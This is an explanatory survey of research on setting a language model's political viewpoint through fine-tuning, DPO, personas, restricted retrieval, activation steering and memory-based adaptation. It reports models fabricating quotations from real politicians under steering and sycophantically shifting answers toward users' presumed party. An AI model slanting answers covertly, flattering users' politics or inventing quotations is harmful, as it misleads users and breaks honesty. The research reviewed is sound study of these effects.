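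During supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a question and predicts the example answer word by word. The training program measures the error with a loss, which is high when the model gave the example's words a low probability. For a question x and an answer made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the question is whether to raise the minimum wage and the example answer begins with "No". If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.30 to the loss. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make "No" more likely. Once the probability reaches 0.5, the word adds only 0.69. The same internal numbers help produce answers to other questions, so thousands of these adjustments can change what the model writes about policies that no example mentions.

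Rozado built RightWingGPT from Davinci, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and spent less than $300 on computing for all the trials, training and testing. On political orientation tests that he had not used for training, its answers were consistently right of centre. People he invited to a private demonstration agreed that its answers leaned right.

This was good evidence that a model's viewpoint could be changed cheaply, but the test was fairly easy. Political quizzes tend to cover the same disputes, such as taxes and the death penalty, so a new quiz may not contain new questions. Rozado also didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of non-political text, which would have shown how much the scores change after any further training.

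For the 2024 paper, he used much more text and a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. He trained three versions, each on published writing and on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in the desired style. The table gives the size of each training set in text snippets and in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

| Model | Main published sources | Snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
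| RightWingGPT (second version) | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | Institute for Cultural Evolution, Steve McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre than either. The results were similar across all 11 tests. Training the two partisan models cost about $2,000 in total, according to an essay quoted in *How Chatbots became Political*.

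GPT-3.5 Turbo could already write conservative arguments on request, since it wrote some of RightWingGPT's training data. So Rozado's training changed the model's default response but probably didn't teach it many new opinions.

McIntosh, who co-founded the Institute for Cultural Evolution, proposed DepolarizingGPT to Rozado as a way to reduce polarisation. According to The Fulcrum, the institute's policy proposals try to combine progressive, modernist and traditional values, and the chatbot applies the same approach in a three-answer format. It scores near the political centre because its answers try to integrate left and right, so fine-tuning can train a model to compromise as well as to take a side. But the training text for that compromise came largely from one think tank and one book.

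### Training on opposed answers

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model answers to imitate, and direct preference optimization (DPO) also gives it answers to avoid. In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used both methods to create left- and right-leaning versions of two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Reda said the ultimate goal was to build models that could "capture the entire spectrum of opinions on social and political problems" (quoted in Brown University, *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies*, 2024).

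The team started with posts from Truth Social for the right-leaning versions and from Democratic forums on Reddit for the left-leaning ones. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, removed posts that had little substance or didn't fit the intended ideology. It then wrote a question for each remaining post, so that the post could serve as the answer. This produced about 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for supervised fine-tuning.

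Social media posts were poor training examples. After training on them, Llama 3 8B generated an answer agreeing that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, but the reason given, "unemployment is a sign of a bad economy", supports disagreeing. The team therefore used the larger model to write a new, better-organised answer to each question from the same political side, with the post as a starting point.

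To make preference pairs, the team matched each of these answers with an opposing one. For the right-leaning set, they told the larger model to write the alternative answer as a supporter of the Democratic Party. They also told it to keep the length and argument points similar, according to the extended version of *PoliTune* (2024). This is sensible, because if the preferred answers were always longer, the model could learn to write long answers instead of conservative ones. The team produced about 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs. A company could also collect such pairs from its users' ratings, and if those users were partisan, the pairs would reflect their slant.

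In one pair, the question is how to check the credibility of sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends cross-checking several outlets and fact-checking websites, and names *The New York Times* and the BBC. This pair trains the model on which sources to trust as well as which policies to support, so it could also affect the accuracy of factual answers.

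#### Changing a small share of the model

Agiza and colleagues didn't retrain the whole of either model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that adds a small correction to some of the large grids of numbers, called weight matrices, that determine a model's output. If W is an original matrix, the corrected matrix is:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts only A and B, which are much thinner. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α sets the strength of the correction. PoliTune used a rank of 16 and an α of 32. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. The team could therefore train each model on a single graphics processor.

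#### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. Let x be the question, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The margin m measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one:

$$m = \ln\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_- \mid x)}$$

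Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π with the label "start" is the probability from the frozen copy. The loss for the pair is:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is closely related to the reward-model formula from the first section. If an answer's score is β times the log of its change in probability, σ(βm) is the predicted chance that a rater picks the preferred answer.

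Suppose a left-leaning model assigns a log-probability of −60 to a conservative answer on taxes and −55 to a progressive one. The progressive answer is then about 148 times as likely (e⁵ ≈ 148). Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

After some training, both answers have a log-probability of −58. The conservative answer has risen by 2 and the progressive one has fallen by 3, so the margin is 5. With β at 0.1, the value PoliTune used, the loss is:

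$$-\ln \sigma(0.1 \times 5) = -\ln(0.622) \approx 0.474$$

The model is now equally likely to give either answer, but the loss is still well above zero, so training continues to push their probabilities apart. The predicted chance reaches 90 percent only at a margin of about 22, whereas with a β of 0.5 it would do so at 4.4. A low β therefore lets the model move further from its starting point before the training signal weakens.

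The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. If the conservative answer had fallen from −60 to −61 and the progressive one from −55 to −61, the margin would also be 5. The model would then be less likely to give either answer and more likely to write something else. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model expresses the desired viewpoint, so developers have to read what it writes.

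#### What PoliTune achieved

Agiza and colleagues tracked the models during training by having GPT-4 score their answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right) and by giving them the Political Compass Test. On both measures, the models moved in the intended direction. Models trained on preference pairs also wrote longer, more coherent answers than models trained on raw posts. But the pairs contained cleaner text as well as rejected answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from DPO.

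The GPT-4 scores also rest on only five listed questions, two of which are identical. All of them are directly about the model's ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders. A model could learn to praise politicians on its assigned side without applying a consistent outlook to housing or healthcare. Some answers were poor even on these direct questions. When asked about its ideology, a version of Mistral trained on left-leaning posts called itself "a libertarian" and ended with the unrelated words "can't afford it".

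### Does training on one topic spread to others?

A model trained to hold a viewpoint needs to apply it to subjects that its training examples don't cover. A developer who only wants to correct a slanted answer on gun control needs the correction to stay within that subject, because changing the model's answers on race as well would be a side effect.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested this with about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on roughly 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, after removing questions that also touched on the other topics. A model's score was its share of right-leaning responses minus its share of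 left-leaning ones, so a model with 70 percent left-leaning, 20 percent neutral and 10 percent right-leaning responses would score −0.6.

The change spread well beyond the topic used in training. For example, after training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. Its answers also shifted more than those of the smaller Llama model.

Small amounts of data were sometimes enough to shift a model's answers. When the team trained Llama on just 100 right-leaning answers about gender, its answers on the economy and race moved clearly to the right. But on immigration, 100 right-leaning answers about gender had almost no effect, while 100 left-leaning ones moved the model from near neutral to about −0.7. Training on 1,000 partisan answers also shifted the model when the team mixed them with about 52,000 general-purpose examples, where they made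 up only 2 percent of the total.

The test, however, encouraged the models to take sides. Each question followed an instruction to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", though the instruction also allowed a neutral perspective. Few users would add such an instruction to a question about taxes. The scores therefore show which side a model takes when asked for a political answer, and its default response may differ.

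Chen and colleagues dealt more fully with another weakness, which was that GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results. Its judgements might therefore have reflected its own partisan phrasing rather than a change in the models' political position. To check this, the team gave the trained models the Political Compass Test, which was written by people, and also had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the answers. The models again moved in the direction of their training.

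#### Political neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of this spread inside four small Llama and Qwen models. They studied neurons, units in the network that each produce a number, called an activation, in response to the text. For each of Chen and colleagues' six topics, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model and ran both on the same text. They then measured how far each neuron's activation differed between the copies, where N is the number of positions in the text:

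$$D_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_{i,j}^{\text{right}} - a_{i,j}^{\text{left}}\right)^2}$$

For each topic, the researchers selected the 5 percent of neurons with the largest differences. They called the neurons selected for all six topics general political neurons and the rest topic-specific neurons. The general ones made up about 4.35 percent of all neurons and the topic-specific ones about 0.65 percent. About 87 percent of the neurons selected for any one topic were selected for all six. This overlap is more informative than the 5 percent total, which is a cutoff the researchers chose and doesn't measure how much of a model is devoted to politics.

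A neuron can differ between the two copies without affecting the model's politics. To test whether the neurons they had found did affect it, the team copied those neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original while it wrote its answers. Copying the general neurons' activations moved the answers to the right on all the topics, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected their own topic.

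The team then repeated the right-leaning training with the general neurons frozen, so that training could not change their settings. It measured spread as the typical change in score on the five topics outside the training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average spread fell from 0.63 to 0.42, while the model still moved to the right on the topic in the training data. Freezing randomly chosen neurons instead didn't reduce the spread.

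Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction as 20 percent, which roughly matches the drop of 0.2 points on their scale. As a share of the original spread, the reduction in their tables is 33 to 40 percent, depending on the model, so well over half of the spread remained. For Llama 3.1 8B, freezing roughly halved the spread from training on crime but barely changed the spread from training on science.

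The prompts in this study also asked the models for responses with a political leaning. The judge could label each response only as left or right, so even a balanced response would have been labeled as one or the other.

The spread may reflect how political opinions go together in the training text. People who write in favour of gun rights often favour lower taxes too, so a model that learns to sound like them on guns may also adopt their other views. If so, it should be easier to train a conventional conservative or progressive model than one that supports both gun rights and a large welfare state. None of these experiments tried such a combination.

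#### From encyclopedia articles to debates

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained two models on encyclopedia articles and measured how readily the models accepted arguments from left- and right-leaning users. The articles came from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both training sets used the same 52,304 political subjects, so they differed mainly in how they covered those subjects.

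Each trained model then debated simulated users over five turns. Left- and right-leaning users defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-leaning user might oppose it because it expands government. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted left-leaning users' arguments than right-leaning users' arguments, after adjusting for factors such as the user's apparent expertise.

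| Model | No extra training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed left-leaning users' advantage in both models. The smaller model's result of −1.2 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the paper describes that model's pattern as a reversal.

The Wikipedia versions serve as a control. Training on Wikipedia also reduced the gap, by 5.7 points in the larger model, so part of the change after training on Grokipedia may come from additional training of any kind. The difference between the Grokipedia and Wikipedia versions, 14.4 points in the smaller model and 8.5 in the larger, is better evidence that the content of the articles mattered.

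The result also qualifies PoliTune's finding that training on plain text without questions and answers was an inefficient way to change a model's politics. Elbouanani and colleagues used plain articles but far more text, about 165 to 172 million tokens. Unlike PoliTune, they measured whether a model became more open to a conservative's arguments. A model can do so and still give progressive answers of its own, so the experiment doesn't show that Grokipedia gave either model a right-wing viewpoint.

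### Could any training have moved the scores?

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that fine-tuning can change a model's political score even when the training text has nothing to do with politics. They trained separate copies of four small open models on eight datasets, one political and one non-political for each of four tasks, such as summarising text or answering questions. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test with ten prompts and several settings, for 2,693 completed tests.

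Four models, four tasks and two scales (economic and social) gave 32 comparisons for each kind of text. Non-political text changed scores by a statistically significant amount in 26 of them, and political text in 24. Results on a second quiz, 8 Values, led the team to the same conclusion. Kamal and colleagues doubt that such quizzes measure political bias in models at all, because people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulas.

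Their count shows how often the scores changed, but not how far or in which direction. After the model Gemma was trained on a classification task, for example, the evidence that its social score had changed was weak with non-political text (p = 0.04) and very strong with political text (p < 10⁻¹³). The team also chose its political datasets for their subject matter, not for arguing one side. Texts from both sides could push a model in different directions and leave little net effect. The study therefore doesn't rule out that partisan training is more effective than neutral training.

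It does show that a changed quiz score is weak evidence by itself. This is a serious problem for the first RightWingGPT, which had no comparison model, but less so for Chen and colleagues and for PoliTune, because they trained models in both directions. If fine-tuning merely disturbed the scores, the left- and right-trained models should have moved in similar ways, but they moved in opposite directions. However, Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 also moved left after training on the general-purpose examples alone, so part of any leftward change in their experiment may have nothing to do with the left-leaning answers.

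### What a convincing demonstration would need

A better experiment would start with identical copies of a current model. Researchers would train one on left-leaning answers, one on right-leaning answers and one on non-political answers of the same length and style, and leave another unchanged. They would repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance. The non-political copy would show how much any training shifts the scores, so researchers could measure how much more the political content shifts them.

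The test should use ordinary questions, such as "Should my city build more housing?", without requesting a political answer. Some should cover topics that aren't in the training data. People from both parties should rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them, as in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. A multiple-choice quiz could supplement these ratings but shouldn't replace them.

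Researchers should also continue the conversation after the first answer, to see whether the model keeps its position when a user objects. A model that recommends lower taxes but gives up that position at the first objection has learned how to answer the first question more than how to hold a viewpoint. Researchers should train at least one copy of the model on an unusual mix of positions, such as support for both gun rights and a large welfare state. This would show whether developers can choose a viewpoint freely or can only select a party's usual set of positions. Asking questions with known answers would show whether the training had also made the model less accurate.

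The unchanged copy should take the whole test again with a short instruction to adopt the chosen viewpoint. If the instruction works as well as the training, a developer has little reason to retrain the model.

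## Can a viewpoint be set without retraining?

An operator can change a trained model's political answers by giving it instructions, by choosing the documents it is given, or by altering its internal signals while it runs. Answers can also shift unintentionally when a chatbot adapts to information about the user. None of these changes alters the model's trained weights, so all are fairly easy to undo.

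### Instructions and personas

A political instruction can be very short. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses a system prompt that begins "You are a conservative Republican who holds strong traditional values" and adds one sentence about individual liberty, free markets and limited government. The model then answers as such a person plausibly would. Researchers call this kind of assigned identity a persona.

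A prompt's wording affects a persona's manner as well as its opinions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers first told GPT-4o that it was an American consumer who identified as a Democrat or a Republican. For later experiments, they rewrote the prompt so that the bot would stop claiming to be human and would sound less like a pundit.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a persona changes the political slant of a model's answers. They gave five models three personas based on Pew's groupings of American voters, one on the left, one in the centre and one on the right. Each model then commented on 450 short news items, which GPT-4.1 had written to contain evidence for both sides. Three judge models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The persona affected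 the scores, but the news item mattered more. Differences between individual items explained well over half of the variation in scores, while the persona explained 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model.

The persona had almost no effect on how far a user could move the model, explaining at most 1.3 percent of the variation. An operator who assigns a conservative persona gets a model that starts further right but still shifts towards each user about as much as before.

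Other researchers have found personas more powerful. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, reports that Bućan and colleagues concluded in 2026 that once a system prompt contains a persona, the persona rather than the model determines the answers to political questionnaires. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports much the same for models that run on a person's own computer, and adds that counter-arguments made the personas more partisan and their content more extreme. Fu and colleagues saw what looks like the opposite, but the tasks differ. Playing a partisan in a debate calls for arguing back, while commenting on the news for a particular reader calls for accommodating that reader.

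Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change its effect, so an operator who tests one version can't assume that a reworded version will behave the same way. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), longer persona descriptions typically moved larger models further from their default position than short labels did. Telling a model to accept the premise of each test statement shifted its scores in much the same direction whatever the persona, bringing some personas closer to their intended position and moving others further away.

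The right average position also doesn't guarantee a realistic viewpoint. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated survey respondents matched the public's average opinions but didn't combine opinions the way real people do. A "conservative" persona could have the right overall score but a combination of positions that few conservatives hold.

Developers and operators can write system prompts, and many chatbots let users add standing instructions. An edit takes minutes and can apply to every new conversation, as xAI's changes to Grok's prompt have shown.

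### Restricting the sources

An operator can also limit the model's search tool to a list of approved outlets without changing the model's instructions. The model then receives the user's question along with relevant passages from those outlets only.

Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, found that models tend to carry the ideology of retrieved texts into their responses. The effect varied with the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. Answers resembled the retrieved text most at moderate temperatures and less at low ones. An operator who lowers the temperature to get more repeatable answers may therefore weaken the influence of the chosen sources.

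But a model can change its citations without changing its argument. If asked about the electoral college, it could cite a conservative magazine for the fact that Wyoming has more electors per resident than California, and conclude on its own that this is unfair to Californians. This may partly explain why Truth Search scored left of centre while citing conservative outlets.

The model also chooses among the documents it receives. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same ten search results for each of five questions about the 2026 midterm elections. Three results came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, and the tenth made a false or conspiratorial claim. Given no other information, all six models favoured left-leaning publishers in their first three citations. The OpenAI models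 cited only about three of the ten sources per answer. Restricting the results to one side would stop the model from choosing between sides, but it would still decide which article to rely on and which facts to take from it.

Checking facts against sources won't catch this kind of slant. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) gives a model one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article and traces each fact in the answer to its source. The answer can amplify one side's selective framing even when the articles support every statement.

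Source restriction is mainly a tool for operators, although a user can ask a chatbot to rely on particular outlets. It is also the easiest method for a user to notice because the citations are usually on the page, though the page doesn't list the outlets the operator left out.

### Activation steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing components called attention heads. Each head gathers information from earlier words and outputs a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads. Activation steering changes some of the heads' outputs while the model is writing.

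Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, started with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative statements in English. They recorded what each head produced for every statement and averaged the results for each side. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for that head:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{liberal}} - \mu_{\text{conservative}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{liberal}} - \mu_{\text{conservative}} \rVert}$$

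As the model writes, the program changes the head's output x to:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sigma v$$

Here σ measures how much the head's output normally varies along this direction, and α sets how strongly the program shifts it. Suppose a head produced only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for liberal statements and (1, 5) for conservative ones. The difference is (3, −4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). If σ is 0.1 and α is 25, the program adds (1.5, −2) to the head's output for every word, which makes the answer more liberal. Subtracting the same amount makes it more conservative.

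#### Does the direction represent politics?

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that a direction found in this way reflects more than typical liberal and conservative vocabulary. They asked three open models to write statements in the voice of 552 American politicians: the president and everyone who served in Congress between 2019 and 2021. For each attention head, they fitted a simple formula that used the head's output to predict a politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale, which political scientists calculate from voting records. For politicians left out of the fitting, the best heads' predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the real positions.

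To test whether the models had only memorised the scores of well-known politicians, Kim and colleagues applied the same formulas, unchanged, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant at between 0.72 and 0.80, a result that memorised voting scores could not have produced.

#### How well steering works

Kim and colleagues then used the formulas to steer 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the essays' political slant. Its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between steering strength and an essay's slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for Mistral and Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science. Steering harder than the study's strongest setting made the text incoherent or incomplete.

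Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B through 256 of its attention heads and gave it the Political Compass Test using 11 wordings of the request. Its scores moved as intended with every wording. The steering direction they had found in English also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the model represents politics similarly across these languages.

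In some languages, many answers became unusable. With α at 25, pushing the Turkish answers to the left raised the average number of unusable ones from fewer than 1 to about 33 out of 62, and pushing the Romanian answers to the right raised it from about 3 to 26. Slovenian answers got only slightly worse. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) tries to reduce such differences by finding a separate direction in each of several languages, including Urdu and Punjabi, and then aligning these directions. It aims to weaken a model's political lean, not to give it a new one.

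#### More than one political direction

A single direction from left to right can mix up different disagreements. For example, France's National Front, which most people place on the far right, supported left-leaning economic policies. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. They had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about each of 970 news headlines, such as one favouring economic equality and another favouring free markets. They then searched for the directions inside eight small open models.

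In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, was closely aligned with the direction for state authority, which the team classed as right-wing. Their similarity was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same direction. By a late layer, it had fallen to −0.17. Separate directions could let a developer move a model left on taxes and right on religion.

The strength of the steering was again hard to set. When Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, a moderate push to the right made it support inheritance while still mentioning concerns. A stronger push kept the opinion but made the sentences less coherent. In another test, on raising taxes on the rich, a push to the right made negative words the most likely continuation in the model's middle layers. In the last two layers, the most likely continuation became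 the start of "subjective", as if the model was about to decline to give an opinion. Safety training may have caused this, and if so, it can partly cancel the steering.

#### Invented quotations

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) reports a more serious side effect: the steered model repeatedly attributed invented statements to real people, most of them from the side that matched the steering. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, then steered the model along it as it completed 150 political prompts. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be more equitable when steered left, but when steered right it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the criticism to a Republican congressman. Tam could not trace the words to him.

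Steering changed the model's style more reliably than its positions. When Tam steered it to the right on repealing Obamacare, it still produced text that opposed repeal and cited medical associations. Removing the partisan direction didn't make the model neutral. It then described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care" and wrote that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. One of the invented bylines also appeared after this removal, so steering isn't the only cause of the fabrications. The prompts were unfinished sentences, which may have led the model to imitate news articles, including their quotations.

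The effects also extended to some nonpolitical questions. Asked for the best places to move to in the United States, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when Tam pushed it left, and cities including Oklahoma City, Omaha and Des Moines when she pushed it right. Tam judged that advice on cars and home energy didn't change.

Steering has uncertain effects outside politics too. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that its effect varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer, and can weaken on unfamiliar text. On some inputs, a direction can have the opposite of its usual effect, according to research cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Kim, Gurgurov, Hu, Tam and their respective colleagues all steered models with at most 8 billion internal numbers, far smaller than the leading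 chatbots.

Only someone with access to a model's internals can steer it. The developer has this access, as does anyone who downloads an open model, but customers of a closed model do not. Users have no way to detect that a model has been steered.

### When the model adapts to its user

A prompt can assign the model a political role ("You are a conservative") or describe the user ("I am a conservative"). *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) points out that users can also reveal their politics unintentionally, through saved settings or the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. Törnberg and Schimmel showed how strongly one sentence about the user can affect a model's answers on a multiple-choice test. Longer conversations and real user accounts give a better idea of what happens in practice than such tests do.

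#### Labels and opinions

Besides assigning personas, Fu and colleagues gave 13 models a short description of the user's political group that stated no opinion. Every model shifted towards the position it associated with that group. The largest shifts, in the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, reached 9 points on a scale from −10 to +10.

Models that responded strongly to the label tended to respond weakly to an opinion the user expressed, and vice versa. Kimi even moved away from the opinions users expressed. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both moved to the right by almost 7 points, following the user's group rather than the opinion.

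The design probably enlarged these effects. The prompt asked for an opinion in at most 200 words, which discouraged the model from giving both sides. It also told the model not to mention the user's group, which barred it from citing the group as a reason for choosing a side.

#### Six assistants and 7,500 conversations

Timoneda registered the methods and main comparisons of a larger experiment before collecting data. A scripted user gradually revealed a view on a topic over seven messages, asked for the model's opinion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. Two judge models recorded whether each answer took a position and, if so, which one. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without choosing one, so his refusal count includes what other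 researchers would call balanced responses.

GPT-5.5 refused to take a position on abortion only 7 percent of the time. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its average position ranged from 8.4 for liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. The other five models refused at least 76 percent of the time, and Google's Gemma 4 refused all 900 times. DeepSeek V4 Flash took few positions, but they ranged from 8.2 to 0.1 depending on the user. Grok 4.3's positions ranged from 4.1 to 0.1, so even liberal users got fairly restrictive answers.

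Claude Opus 4.8 differed mainly in which users it took a position with. It did so in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Some of those positions were liberal and some conservative, so it wasn't simply agreeing with the user. This is still unequal treatment, and no user could discover it from a single conversation.

The results for models that usually refuse are fragile because they are based on the few answers that took a position. Timoneda tested whether the results would hold if all the missing answers had gone in the opposite direction. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's adaptation passed this very demanding test.

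Every model readily agreed with users about pizza, which shows that the models can adapt and that developers trained or built in their restraint on abortion. Five of the six kept their positions on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Grok also kept adapting to the user on gun control, which the user had not mentioned before. Timoneda compared two releases and found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

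These users stated their views on the same topic they then asked about and insisted on an answer. Timoneda also accessed the closed models through the developers' programming interfaces, without the consumer apps' memory and system prompts. So the experiment shows more about what the models can do under pressure than about what a typical user sees.

#### Real accounts before an election

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test that Princeton University researchers ran on real accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic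 side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the team had to separate the effect of memory from chance. They took the average difference in slant between answers with and without memory, and subtracted the average difference between two answers with the same memory setting. This left a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party.

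This small average could mean that every answer moved slightly, or that about one in twelve moved by a full point and the rest not at all. The second would matter more to the people affected. In one published example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

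The judges found such a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory was the cause. The researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. They call their analysis preliminary. It may also miss some personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off.

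#### Memory and citations

Hagar studied citations instead of arguments. The experiment used an agent, a model that can use tools such as web search, and added one sentence of memory before each question. The ten search results stayed the same, so any change in citations had to come from the model's choices among them.

The memory "The user identifies as a Republican" moved the first three citations to the right by 0.125 on a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). This is about the same as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. For a Democrat, the shift to the left was 0.035 and not statistically significant, possibly because the citations already leaned left. Memories that the user was a professor or an estate agent had no detectable effect, nor did one about a houseplant.

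Naming a favourite publisher had a much larger effect, raising the chance that it appeared among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election moved citations to the right about as much as the Republican identity did. It also increased citations of the false or conspiratorial article by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Most of this increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which went from citing the article in 24 percent of its answers to 54 percent. OpenAI's models never cited it. A model can cite an article to rebut it, so these figures measure exposure, not endorsement.

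In Princeton's audit, the slant of the text changed but the sources did not. Hagar found that the sources changed, but he did not measure the slant of the text. Users who judge a chatbot's politics by its citations could therefore miss a change in slant or assume one that didn't happen.

### How these methods compare with retraining

| Method | Who can use it | What it requires | How to undo it | What the user can see |
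|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Developers, and others with an open model or a fine-tuning service | Example answers and computing, often for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars | Return to the earlier version | Nothing, unless the company discloses it |
| Instructions | Developers, operators and often users | Minutes of writing, plus testing | Delete the text | Usually only the user's own instructions |
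| Restricted sources | Mainly operators | A search tool and a list of outlets | Change the list | The citations, but not the excluded outlets |
| Activation steering | Anyone with access to the model's internals | Contrasting statements, a graphics processor and careful tuning | Stop adding the direction | Nothing |
| Adaptation to the user | No one has to choose it | Information about the user | Turn memory off or start a new chat | Rarely anything, since users don't see other people's answers |

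Reversibility usually matters more than cost in choosing between a persona and retraining, because retraining a small model is also cheap. An operator can remove a persona the same day it receives complaints, but a company can just as quickly change a chatbot's politics without telling anyone. Retraining at least produces a separate version of the model that researchers can test and compare with the last one.

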